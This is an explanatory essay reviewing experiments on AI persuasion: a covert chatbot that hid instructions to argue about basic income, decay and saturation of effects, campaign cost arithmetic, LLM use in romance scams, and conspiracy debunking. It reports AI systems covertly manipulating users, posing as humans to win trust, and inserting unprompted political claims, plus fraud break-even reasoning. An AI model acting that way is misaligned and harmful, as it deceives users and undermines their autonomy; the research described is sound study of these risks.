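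The team chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, views on it don't divide neatly by party, and it can come up naturally when people ask about jobs, money or automation. The team instructed the model to watch for such moments and add a sentence or two for or against the policy, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The model could do this at most once per conversation, and was to say nothing about the policy if no opening came.

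The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. So they changed the platform for all three groups, first adding an economic news story to the daily digest and later adding suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

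The topic was easier to raise than most. About 1.8% of conversations on the platform were about economic problems and 4.5% were about everyday money and work, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

At the end of the eight weeks, participants answered three questions about basic income. The group that then had the open conversation answered them again straight afterwards.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
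|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval starts at zero. On the yes/no question about $1,500 a month, the interval runs from −1.6 to +3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign of gradual build-up.

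### Why rarity isn't the whole explanation

Covert persuasion failed partly because so few people received it, but that doesn't fully explain why the effect was so small. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% above partly because some mentions hedged or didn't take the assigned side.) If each of those people had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the whole group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect.

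They made the same point by dividing the effect by the share of people the instructions had actually reached:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

If the instructions affected only people who were covertly argued with, the covert argument had about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

A second test asked whether people who gave the chatbot more openings to persuade them were persuaded more. To predict who would give the most openings, the researchers reran participants' earlier conversations with the hidden instructions. During the experiment, the top third of participants by predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that openings make no difference, because the overall effect was only 0.034 standard deviations, which left little room to find one. The confidence interval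 includes an increase of up to 0.038 standard deviations for people with more predicted openings than average, which is larger than the overall effect.

Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it finished, whereas a covert mention could have happened weeks before the survey. Among participants who had an opening for a covert mention in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. This comparison isn't randomised, because openings depended on what people happened to discuss, but it suggests that the often-quoted tenfold difference is partly due to the longer delay before the covert effect was measured. The researchers had planned a later survey to see how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

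Reaching only half the group cuts the effect roughly in half, and measuring it late may halve it again. That leaves a factor of about two and a half still to explain, most likely because a passing remark is a weak argument. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically did so in 54 words in the middle of a conversation about something else, and nobody had to think about the policy or defend a view of it.

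The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, open conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option.

Hiding the aim does not seem to prevent persuasion either. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. Afterwards the first group was 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second, and part of the difference remained three weeks later. The chatbot hid its purpose, as it later did with basic income, but here the whole conversation was about the topic. The two tests used different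 subjects and comparison groups, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Still, this result suggests that the lack of sustained discussion mattered more than the secrecy in the basic income test.

### What the experiment can't settle

The study covers one fairly easy issue, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised questions or in a prominent election. They also paid people to hold ten conversations a week and gave them prompts about the economy, so ordinary users would probably have given the chatbot fewer openings. The 0.034 estimate may well be too high for the same chatbot with the same instructions outside the study.

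But a determined company could do more than the researchers did. The researchers changed only the models' instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained, and did not train the models to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the experiment, whereas many people have used a commercial one for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

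A company could also push a general political outlook instead of a single policy. It would then have opportunities in many more conversations, but outside auditors would have more altered answers to find. The 5.75% of Claude conversations that touch on politics or social issues is a better measure of those opportunities than the 0.51% about elections.

A gain of one percentage point in support would also matter more for a chatbot company than for a campaign. It would add 10,000 supporters for every million users. At the published cost of $48 to $74 each, a campaign would pay $480,000 to $740,000 for that many, assuming a changed mind about basic income is worth as much as one about tuition. The company would pay only for a few extra words of output. The true effect may be zero, but even a small effect could matter in a close election if the company had a hundred million users, as Velez and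 colleagues acknowledge.

### What a company could gain by arguing openly

Since brief remarks have so little effect, a company that wanted more influence could have its chatbot argue at length whenever a user raised the relevant subject. If 34% of users raised it at least once in eight weeks (the upper estimate for elections), and each then had a full conversation with the 21-point effect, support across all users would rise by about seven points instead of one.

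The actual effect would be much smaller than that. Many people who ask about an election want to know where to vote, and they can ignore an argument they didn't request. The 21-point figure was also measured minutes after the conversation, on an issue where opinions are easy to change. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved American voters' candidate preferences much less.

The company would also be much more likely to annoy its users. Even with the restrained version, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher for bias than the ordinary chatbot's users did. They were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation was more persuasive but also more obvious, raising the ratings for trying to persuade and for bias by 1.55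 and 1.28 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much.

It's unclear how many customers a company would lose by doing this. People in the covert group said they were less inclined to continue, but their trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent didn't detectably fall. The message count is weak evidence that customers would stay, because the study paid people to keep chatting. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor in a minute, though many might not bother over an occasional slanted answer.

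The researchers also used a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer, to score covert and open replies to the same 437 opening messages. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply mentioned basic income. This was a simulation, but companies use similar models to train their chatbots, so a company that made its chatbot argue more would be working against its own measure of a good answer.

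Users and journalists can also notice when a chatbot inserts claims unprompted. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claims reached many people because they appeared whether or not users had raised the topic, and the episode soon became national news.

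A campaign can try to change the sources a chatbot reads, even though it has no access to the chatbot's instructions. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to treat their websites as reference material and to publish pages that start from a problem, as a voter's question does. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. The user has already asked the question and wants the answer, so the campaign pays nothing to start the conversation. Velez and colleagues think slanted sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they used, but they didn't test this.

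## Do the effects shrink with time, repetition and reach?

Sceptics often argue that the effects of AI persuasion wear off or level out, which can mean four things. Opinions may drift back after the conversation ends. A repeat conversation with the same person may add little. A campaign may reach the most willing and persuadable people early on, then have to pay more to reach everyone else. Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. The evidence is fairly good on how opinions fade, limited on repetition, and mostly indirect on reach and rivalry. It helps to separate these claims because a campaign can work around fading effects by talking to people in the week of the vote, but timing won't solve the problem of running out of people who are willing to talk.

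### How much of the effect lasts

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who recontacted participants from their 2026 paper in September of that year. About two thirds of the original participants in the policy experiments (2,782 people) rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

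The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the initial effect. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a person.

The effect lasted for months, which the researchers argue is hard to explain if participants were just telling them what they wanted to hear. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had wondered whether the AI's effect would fade faster, because its long, quick messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last.

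About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and chose how much of it to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. But people had made their original donations straight after the conversation, so the fading did not reduce the amount already raised. Decay only matters when people decide some time after the conversation.

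Much of the fading seems to happen early. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months. The 14% that remained after five to ten months in the later study suggests that fading slows and a small part of the change lasts. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

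For candidates rather than policies, the main evidence comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump, and estimated how much had lasted with a regression:

*change after a month = a + b × change straight after the conversation + c × initial view*

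*b* measures how much of the effect remains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For candidate preference, *b* was 0.34, but it would be 0.25 if the about 16% of participants who didn't return had all gone back to their original views.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the later effects as weaker but still evident, and Vargiu and Nai treat the remaining third as an answer to critics who thought the initial shifts too volatile to matter. But *b* compares each person's later change with their earlier change, whatever caused it, so someone who moved towards Trump while arguing with the pro-Harris chatbot, and stayed there, would also raise *b*.

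A more direct test compares people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with those who talked to the pro-Trump one. After a month, the difference in their candidate preference was 26% of its original size and no longer statistically significant. Lin and colleagues note that this test has little power when the effect is small and some participants have dropped out. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect in 41% of scenarios, compared with 85% for the regression. So the direct test doesn't show that the effect disappeared, but the claim that a third of it lasted depends on a correlation.

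| Study | What people rated | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Social media, five questions | Three weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration policies, five-point index | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | The same policies, yes or no | Five weeks | 43% |
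| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies, 0–100 | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump, 0–100 | Over a month | 25–34% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies, 0–100 | Five to ten months | 14% |

The three-minute film that Chen and colleagues tested kept 56% of its effect on the index, almost the same share as the chatbot, so fading is not a particular weakness of dialogue. Decay raises the cost of a lasting effect by about the same proportion for both, and therefore barely changes their relative cost-effectiveness.

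### Why the scale changes the price

The two rows from Chen and colleagues cover the same people and conversations, and differ only in how the researchers measured support. A small slip from agreement back to neutral erases the whole change on the yes/no measure, but only part of it on the index.

For unpaid Meta recruits, the published estimate of the cost per persuaded person rises from $28 at first to $74 after five weeks, because the rounded yes/no effect it uses falls from 13 points to five.

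An estimate should take its initial and lasting effects from the same question, scored in the same way. For example, applying the 57% persistence on the index to the 13-point effect on the yes/no measure gives a lasting effect of 7.4 points and a cost of about $50. That cost is a third less than the published figure, though the conversations are the same. Borrowing a decay rate from another study is riskier still, because the issue and the model also differ.

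### What a second conversation adds

A persuader could try to make up for decay by talking to people again, but there is very little evidence on how well that works. Participants in the 2026 policy experiments could take part several times, but within each experiment every session covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

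*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) tracked repeated conversations, but its data can't establish whether persuasive effects shrink with repetition. The study recorded 770 Italian adults who each talked to one model about one topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. Everyone talked to a model, so there is no control group to show how opinions would have moved without the conversations. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies and keep people on the subject, not to argue for a particular position. And they measured opinion change by asking people how much the conversation had altered their views, which is a poor guide to whether it did.

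The study is more informative about whether people come back. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations. Each conversation required an opening message of at least 50 words and ten turns, so a less demanding format might keep more people. Still, a campaign that needs four conversations to change opinions lastingly could lose most of its audience before the last one.

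Some evidence suggests that people become more receptive as they get used to a chatbot. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% of behaviour in the conversations in the first session to 28.5% four weeks later. In the covert persuasion experiment, trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before any persuasion began. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them, but add that such long-term use would also be expensive.

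None of this shows that later conversations persuade more, because people can agree with a chatbot while they talk to it without changing their minds for long. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect among people who already trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their weekly surveys also didn't show the effect building up.

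Returns also seem to diminish within a single conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked how often people and models changed their positions during long exchanges. Changes became rarer as the conversation went on, and from the twenty-first turn both sides mostly kept their positions. The persuasive conversations in the British experiments had a median of six turns, so few would have lasted that long. A persuader who comes back a month later with new arguments may do better than one who keeps talking for another hour.

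A repeat conversation might restore the original effect, add to what is left of it, or do nothing, and the experiments so far can't rule out any of these. On the tuition question, for example, the effect fell from about 13 points to about five after five weeks. If a repeat brought it back to 13, it would add eight points, and each extra supporter would cost $46 at the Meta price. If it added 13 points to the remaining five, the cost would be $28 again. If people had already heard all the arguments that could move them, it might add nothing.

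### The last person persuaded costs more than the first

Every cost per persuaded person given so far is an average. The cost of persuading one more person, the marginal cost, equals that average only if the next thousand people are as willing to talk and as open to change as the last thousand.

The people a campaign reaches later will usually be less responsive than those it reaches first. A campaign with good information starts with its best prospects, and even one without it hears first from the people most eager to talk. A campaign reaches audience saturation when it has already contacted most of the people who are willing to listen and might change their minds. Chen and colleagues' projection of 57,000 supporters through Meta doesn't account for saturation, since it applies one response rate to everybody.

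Field campaigns have found that some voters are much easier to persuade than others. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find groups of persuadable voters, who remained persuadable until Election Day. In one state, sending canvassers to these voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing people based on polls, past experience and intuition. A campaign that can find such voters will talk to them first, and the remaining voters will be less persuadable than average.

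The table illustrates how quickly this could raise costs. In this example, a campaign contacts five million people, one million at a time, starting with the best prospects. Each contact costs three cents, and each conversation costs another 17 cents for a frontier model's replies. The first million people respond at about the same rate as people in the paid Meta trial and those who received the Wisconsin texts, and they move by the five points that Chen and colleagues assumed, but the declines after that are invented.

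| People contacted | Share who converse | Lasting effect | People persuaded | Marginal cost per person | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 1.0% | 5 points | 500 | $63 | $63 |
| Second million | 0.7% | 4 points | 280 | $111 | $81 |
| Third million | 0.4% | 3 points | 120 | $256 | $104 |
| Fourth million | 0.2% | 2 points | 40 | $759 | $132 |
| Fifth million | 0.1% | 1 point | 10 | $3,017 | $162 |

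By the end, the campaign has spent about $154,000 to persuade 950 people, an average of $162 each. But each person persuaded in the last million contacts cost 48 times as much as each one in the first million. If an extra supporter is worth $300 to the campaign, it should stop after three million contacts, even though the average cost per person persuaded across all five million is well below $300.

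Cheaper computation would hardly change this, because the model's replies account for only $170 of the $30,170 spent on the last million people. A model that was twice as persuasive throughout would halve every cost in the table, but the last million people would still cost 48 times as much per person persuaded as the first million.

The effect might not shrink as outreach widens, because under Zaller's rules the people who are hardest to reach may be easier to persuade. In the British experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even if the effect stayed at five points for everyone, the falling response rate alone would raise the cost from $63 to $603 per person.

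A campaign can also run out of people to persuade by succeeding. Of the people who opposed a position before talking to the AI in those experiments, 48% supported it afterwards. A persuader who returned the next day would find about half as many opponents, mostly people who had already heard the case and rejected it. Many of the people who had changed their minds would gradually drift back as the effect decayed, so saturation is probably less permanent for opinions than for sales of durable goods such as washing machines.

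### Crowded contests

Field experiments on American elections show that campaigns can achieve little when voters have already heard a great deal. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero on candidate choice across 49 field experiments. They ran nine of these themselves, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports similar results from 59 randomised experiments on political adverts. The effects stayed small whatever the advert said, whoever paid for it and whoever watched it. Velez and colleagues say their covert chatbot's effect, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, is comparable to the effect of such adverts on a candidate's favourability. They predict that covert persuasion would achieve even less in a prominent election, citing Broockman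 and Kalla's later study of the 2020 presidential race, *When and why are campaigns' persuasive effects small?*, and the 49 field experiments.

These field experiments can't show that the two sides cancel each other out, because the other side's adverts and canvassers reach both the treatment and control groups and so drop out of the comparison. An effect of zero means that one more contact added nothing to what voters had already seen and heard. Competition can make a message redundant without cancelling it, for example in a presidential race, where most people know both candidates and many already feel loyal to a party.

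Crowding may not be the whole explanation, since Coppock and colleagues found small effects regardless of context, but the chatbot experiments are consistent with it. The conversations about Harris and Trump moved people by two to three points on a 0–100 scale. Vargiu and Nai point out that the effects reached double digits when the same team had a chatbot discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Fewer voters would have had a settled view of psychedelics than of Donald Trump. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* doubted that even two or three points would mean much in a national election full of competing messages.

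### When rivals cancel out

The experiment on Harris and Trump is better evidence about offsetting, because it had a chatbot on each side. People were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. Each chatbot also made its own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote at all, by 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. If both campaigns had held the same number of conversations with similar people, most of these gains would have offset each other. But each participant talked to only one chatbot, so we don't know what happens to a voter who hears from both.

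Offsetting doesn't mean that a campaign should stop. Imagine that two sides each hold 100,000 conversations at $3.68 apiece. One side's model has a five-point effect and the other's is slightly better, at 5.5 points:

*net gain = (100,000 × 0.055) − (100,000 × 0.05) = 500 people*

The better-equipped side has spent $368,000 for a net gain of 500 supporters, or $736 each. But if it stopped, its rival would gain 5,000 supporters. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep paying for conversations that barely change the result. Because larger models are only slightly more persuasive, a campaign with a somewhat weaker model wouldn't fall far behind.

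The balance breaks down when only one side can hold the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Rich companies, campaigns or states might be the only ones with access to the most capable systems. Or everyone might have access, but the companies that build the models could refuse to let them argue for one side. More hopefully, the researchers also suggest that cheap AI could let small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents, which would make offsetting more likely.

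Sometimes nobody organises a reply, for example when a local planning decision has a developer on one side and a few scattered residents on the other. Even in a well-funded contest, a campaign may not reply because it doesn't know about its opponent's private chats with voters, which, unlike television adverts, leave little public trace unless a user shares them.

A rival that does find out may not need its own chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some people that a chatbot was politically biased before they talked to it. People who got the stronger warning rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. A warning is a single message, so a campaign can broadcast it to millions of people who would never agree to a conversation.

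### Timing, quiet issues and close votes

The simplest way to counter decay is to talk to people just before they decide. On the tuition figures, each supporter then costs $28 instead of $74. AI makes this easier because a campaign no longer has to hire thousands of people for the last week.

Other campaigns will want to advertise in the same week, though, and Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise as a major election approaches. If the price of recruiting someone through Meta doubled, a conversation would cost $7.31 and each supporter $56, which would cancel more than half of the saving.

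Voters in a general election may also be hardest to persuade close to election day. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero, with two exceptions, one of which was contact made long before election day and measured immediately. A presidential campaign can't solve this by changing when it contacts voters, because early persuasion works but fades before the vote, while late persuasion seldom works even though it has little time to fade.

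The timing argument is more convincing for contests that voters have hardly thought about, such as ballot measures and elections for minor offices. People may know little about these even just before the vote, and they have probably heard from fewer campaigns. The Massachusetts result suggests that a conversation can change their views a lot in that situation. But they may not agree to have one, because people seldom volunteer to discuss something that doesn't interest them.

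Defenders of the risk argument can also say that a small effect is enough when the vote is close. How close it has to be depends on reach as well as persuasion:

*largest lead a campaign could overturn = 2 × share of voters who converse × effect*

The factor of 2 is there because a voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 1% of voters have a conversation and the lasting effect is five points, the campaign could overturn a lead of 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 votes in an electorate of a million. With the 13-point effect measured immediately after the conversation, it could overturn a lead of 2,600 votes. These are upper limits, since they assume that people vote the way they answer surveys and that nobody argues back.

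Elections do sometimes end that close, but a campaign has to predict which ones will. In national politics, races that look close attract money from both sides, so voters there hear the most campaign messages and rivals are most likely to respond. An obscure local vote can be just as close but get little attention, so rivals might not respond to a few hundred conversations.

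## Where would cheap dialogue pay off, and what has been seen so far?

A few hundred conversations could swing an obscure local vote, but someone would have to think the result worth paying for. A persuader needs to know what a changed mind is worth as well as what it costs:

*a campaign pays when the value of one persuaded person > cost of one conversation ÷ treatment effect*

The right-hand side is the cost per persuaded person. To break even, a campaign must persuade a share of people equal to the cost of a conversation divided by the value of a success. At $3.68 per conversation, the published estimate for unpaid Meta recruits, a persuader who gains $74 from each success has to persuade 5% of the people who talk, while one who gains $3,680 has to persuade only 0.1%.

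### Breaking even in four settings

Votes have no market price, so a campaign has to multiply the value of winning by the chance that one more vote changes the result. In a race that looks tied, that chance is about

*0.4 ÷ (number of voters × uncertainty about the margin)*

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the forecast margin, and 0.4 is the height of a standard bell curve at its peak. Suppose a state with five million voters could decide a presidential election, the margin is uncertain by four percentage points (200,000 votes), and winning is worth $100 million to the campaign's backers. One more vote then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of changing the result, so it is worth $200 to them.

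If a campaign achieved the 2.1-point gain for Harris found in Lin and colleagues' experiment, each vote would cost $175 and the campaign would just about break even. If the effect faded over a month as much as candidate preference did there, each vote would cost about $670 and the campaign would lose money.

Suppose that a developer will make $1 million if a town of 5,000 voters approves a building scheme, and that the margin is uncertain by ten points, or 500 votes. Each extra vote is then worth $800 to the developer, and winning one costs $74 if the chatbot has the five-point lasting effect seen on policy questions. But if only 1% of the voters talk to the chatbot, those 50 conversations win two or three votes. The net gain is about $1,800, which might not cover the work of setting up the chatbot.

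A charity whose new donors give $50 each makes money only if more than one conversation in 14 produces a donor. The £1 donation experiment, in which people gave away a bonus, can't show whether that rate is realistic. CMOtech reported 115 contributions from 71,000 texts. At three cents a text, each contribution would have cost about $19, so the appeal would make money if the average gift were more than that and none of the donors would have given anyway.

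Fraud has by far the highest payoff. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that victims of one kind of romance scam often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a victim loses $50,000, a criminal paying $3.68 per conversation breaks even with one success in about 13,600 conversations. These scams take weeks, but even if each target cost another $100 in computation, one success in about 480 targets would be enough.

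| Setting | Assumed value of one success | Smallest effect that breaks even | Closest measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election in a decisive state | $200 | 1.8 points | 2.1 points immediately |
| Local vote on a building scheme | $800 | 0.5 points | 5 points after five weeks, on another policy |
| Charity appeal | $50 | 7.4 points | None with people's own money |
| Fraud, with $100 of extra computation | $50,000 | 0.2 points | None with real losses |

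An effect of half a percentage point would be a failure for almost any political campaign, since each supporter would cost $736. With the same effect, the fraudster in the last row would spend about $20,700 on 200 people to steal $50,000. An experiment with 200 people in each group would produce one success on average, which researchers couldn't tell apart from chance. The usual sceptical finding that average effects are small is therefore least reassuring about fraud.

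### Romance scams

Gressel and colleagues studied what they call romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors.

Conversation takes up most of the labour in scams that depend on trust. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, and the researchers expect people to keep doing that part even if models do the rest.

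The gangs already use language models. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main barrier to full automation was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying a company for access to its model.

A frontier model can hold a 14-minute conversation for 17 cents, but these workers earn little or nothing, and a relationship lasting weeks takes far more computation than one short chat. The interviews ended in 2025, and prices have fallen a great deal since, so cost may no longer be a barrier.

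To test whether a model could build trust, the researchers had 22 volunteers text two new conversation partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

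In a group of 22, those percentages represent ten people and four. The two partners recommended different apps, so one request may simply have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and face threats if they fail. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without most people realising it is an AI, but weak evidence that it would steal more money than a practised scammer.

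A model could make it profitable to scam more people even if it were no more persuasive than the workers it replaced. Scam workers currently drop people who seem unlikely to pay much, because building trust takes so long. Suppose that one target in 200 eventually pays. If the conversations cost $200 per target, a gang needs $40,000 from each victim to break even. If they cost $20, it needs only $4,000, and could profit from many people who are now too poor to be worth the effort.

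Conversation filters are unlikely to stop romance-baiting scams. Three widely used moderation tools flagged none of the scam dialogues the researchers tested, probably because friendly messages look harmless until somebody asks for money.

### Recruitment and rare large changes

Extremist recruitment has similar economics. A recruiter may have to talk to one person at a time for weeks, but needs only a few successes and values each one highly. None of the experiments described here tried to recruit anyone, and it is hard to see how researchers could do so ethically.

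The nearest evidence is about belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the modified one in both directions. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false.

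For a recruiter, the average change in belief matters less than how many people change drastically. Belief rose by at least 40 points in 7% of the people who heard the case for the theory, and fell by at least that much in 16% of those who heard the case against it. Large changes were therefore more common toward the truth than away from it. Still, 7% would be a very high success rate for a recruiter who needed only a few converts, if those people went on to act, which the study didn't test.

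In a second conversation, which a real recruiter wouldn't arrange, another chatbot told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief then fell to almost six points below its original level.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first and best-known beneficial use was in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 16.8 points more than that of people who chatted about something else, and the effect showed no significant fading after two months, unlike in most of the policy experiments. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

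*Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

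Replications are a better reason to believe the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments. The original team also repeated it with newer models. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect held even when people thought they were talking to a human. Similar dialogues have reduced belief in health conspiracies (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) and antisemitic ones (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

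These conversations look cheap by the break-even rule. In the first 2024 experiment, 27.4% of believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. At $3.68 per conversation, that comes to about $15 for each person who stops believing, a fifth of the published cost of winning a supporter for a policy. This estimate holds only if believers recruited through adverts are as open to argument as paid survey participants, which is doubtful.

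The value of changing a belief depends on what people do next. Suppose a health agency used the method against vaccine myths, and one person in 20 who gave up a myth then got vaccinated. Each extra vaccination would cost $300. The agency might think that good value, but it would have to find the money, since the benefit goes mostly to the patient and to other people. A scammer can cover the cost with money taken from victims. Cheap dialogue may therefore spread faster in fraud than in debunking, even if debunking does more good per dollar.

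A debunker may not need a full conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) replaced the dialogue with one message replying to the person's own reasons. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to all of it. Instructing the model to persuade without facts or arguments cut the reduction in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a gap of several points.

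Giving everyone the same list of facts seems to work much less well than dialogue. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Dialogue lowered belief by about seven points in each. A fact sheet accounted for only about one of those points. The two papers studied different theories with different models, but together they suggest that much of dialogue's advantage comes from answering a person's own reasons, which a model can do in a single reply. A human debunker would need to know something about every theory people might bring up.

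The benefits may not carry over to the next rumour. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked the same people about a later shooting at a Michigan church. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were no less likely to believe it involved a conspiracy, though they scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* likewise found no lasting improvement in people's ability to judge claims for themselves, so a funder might have to pay again for each new theory.

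### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has not had the visible effects we would expect by now if it were as persuasive as experiments suggest, and that the experiments are misleading because their participants have already volunteered to listen.

The essay's main example is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the adverts had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns tried AI texting, but not many voters replied.

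Most of that money bought adverts, which are one-shot messages even when AI makes them. Campaigns barely used dialogue, so the result is weak evidence about its effects. It also doesn't show how Republicans would have done without the adverts, since a party can lose heavily for many other reasons.

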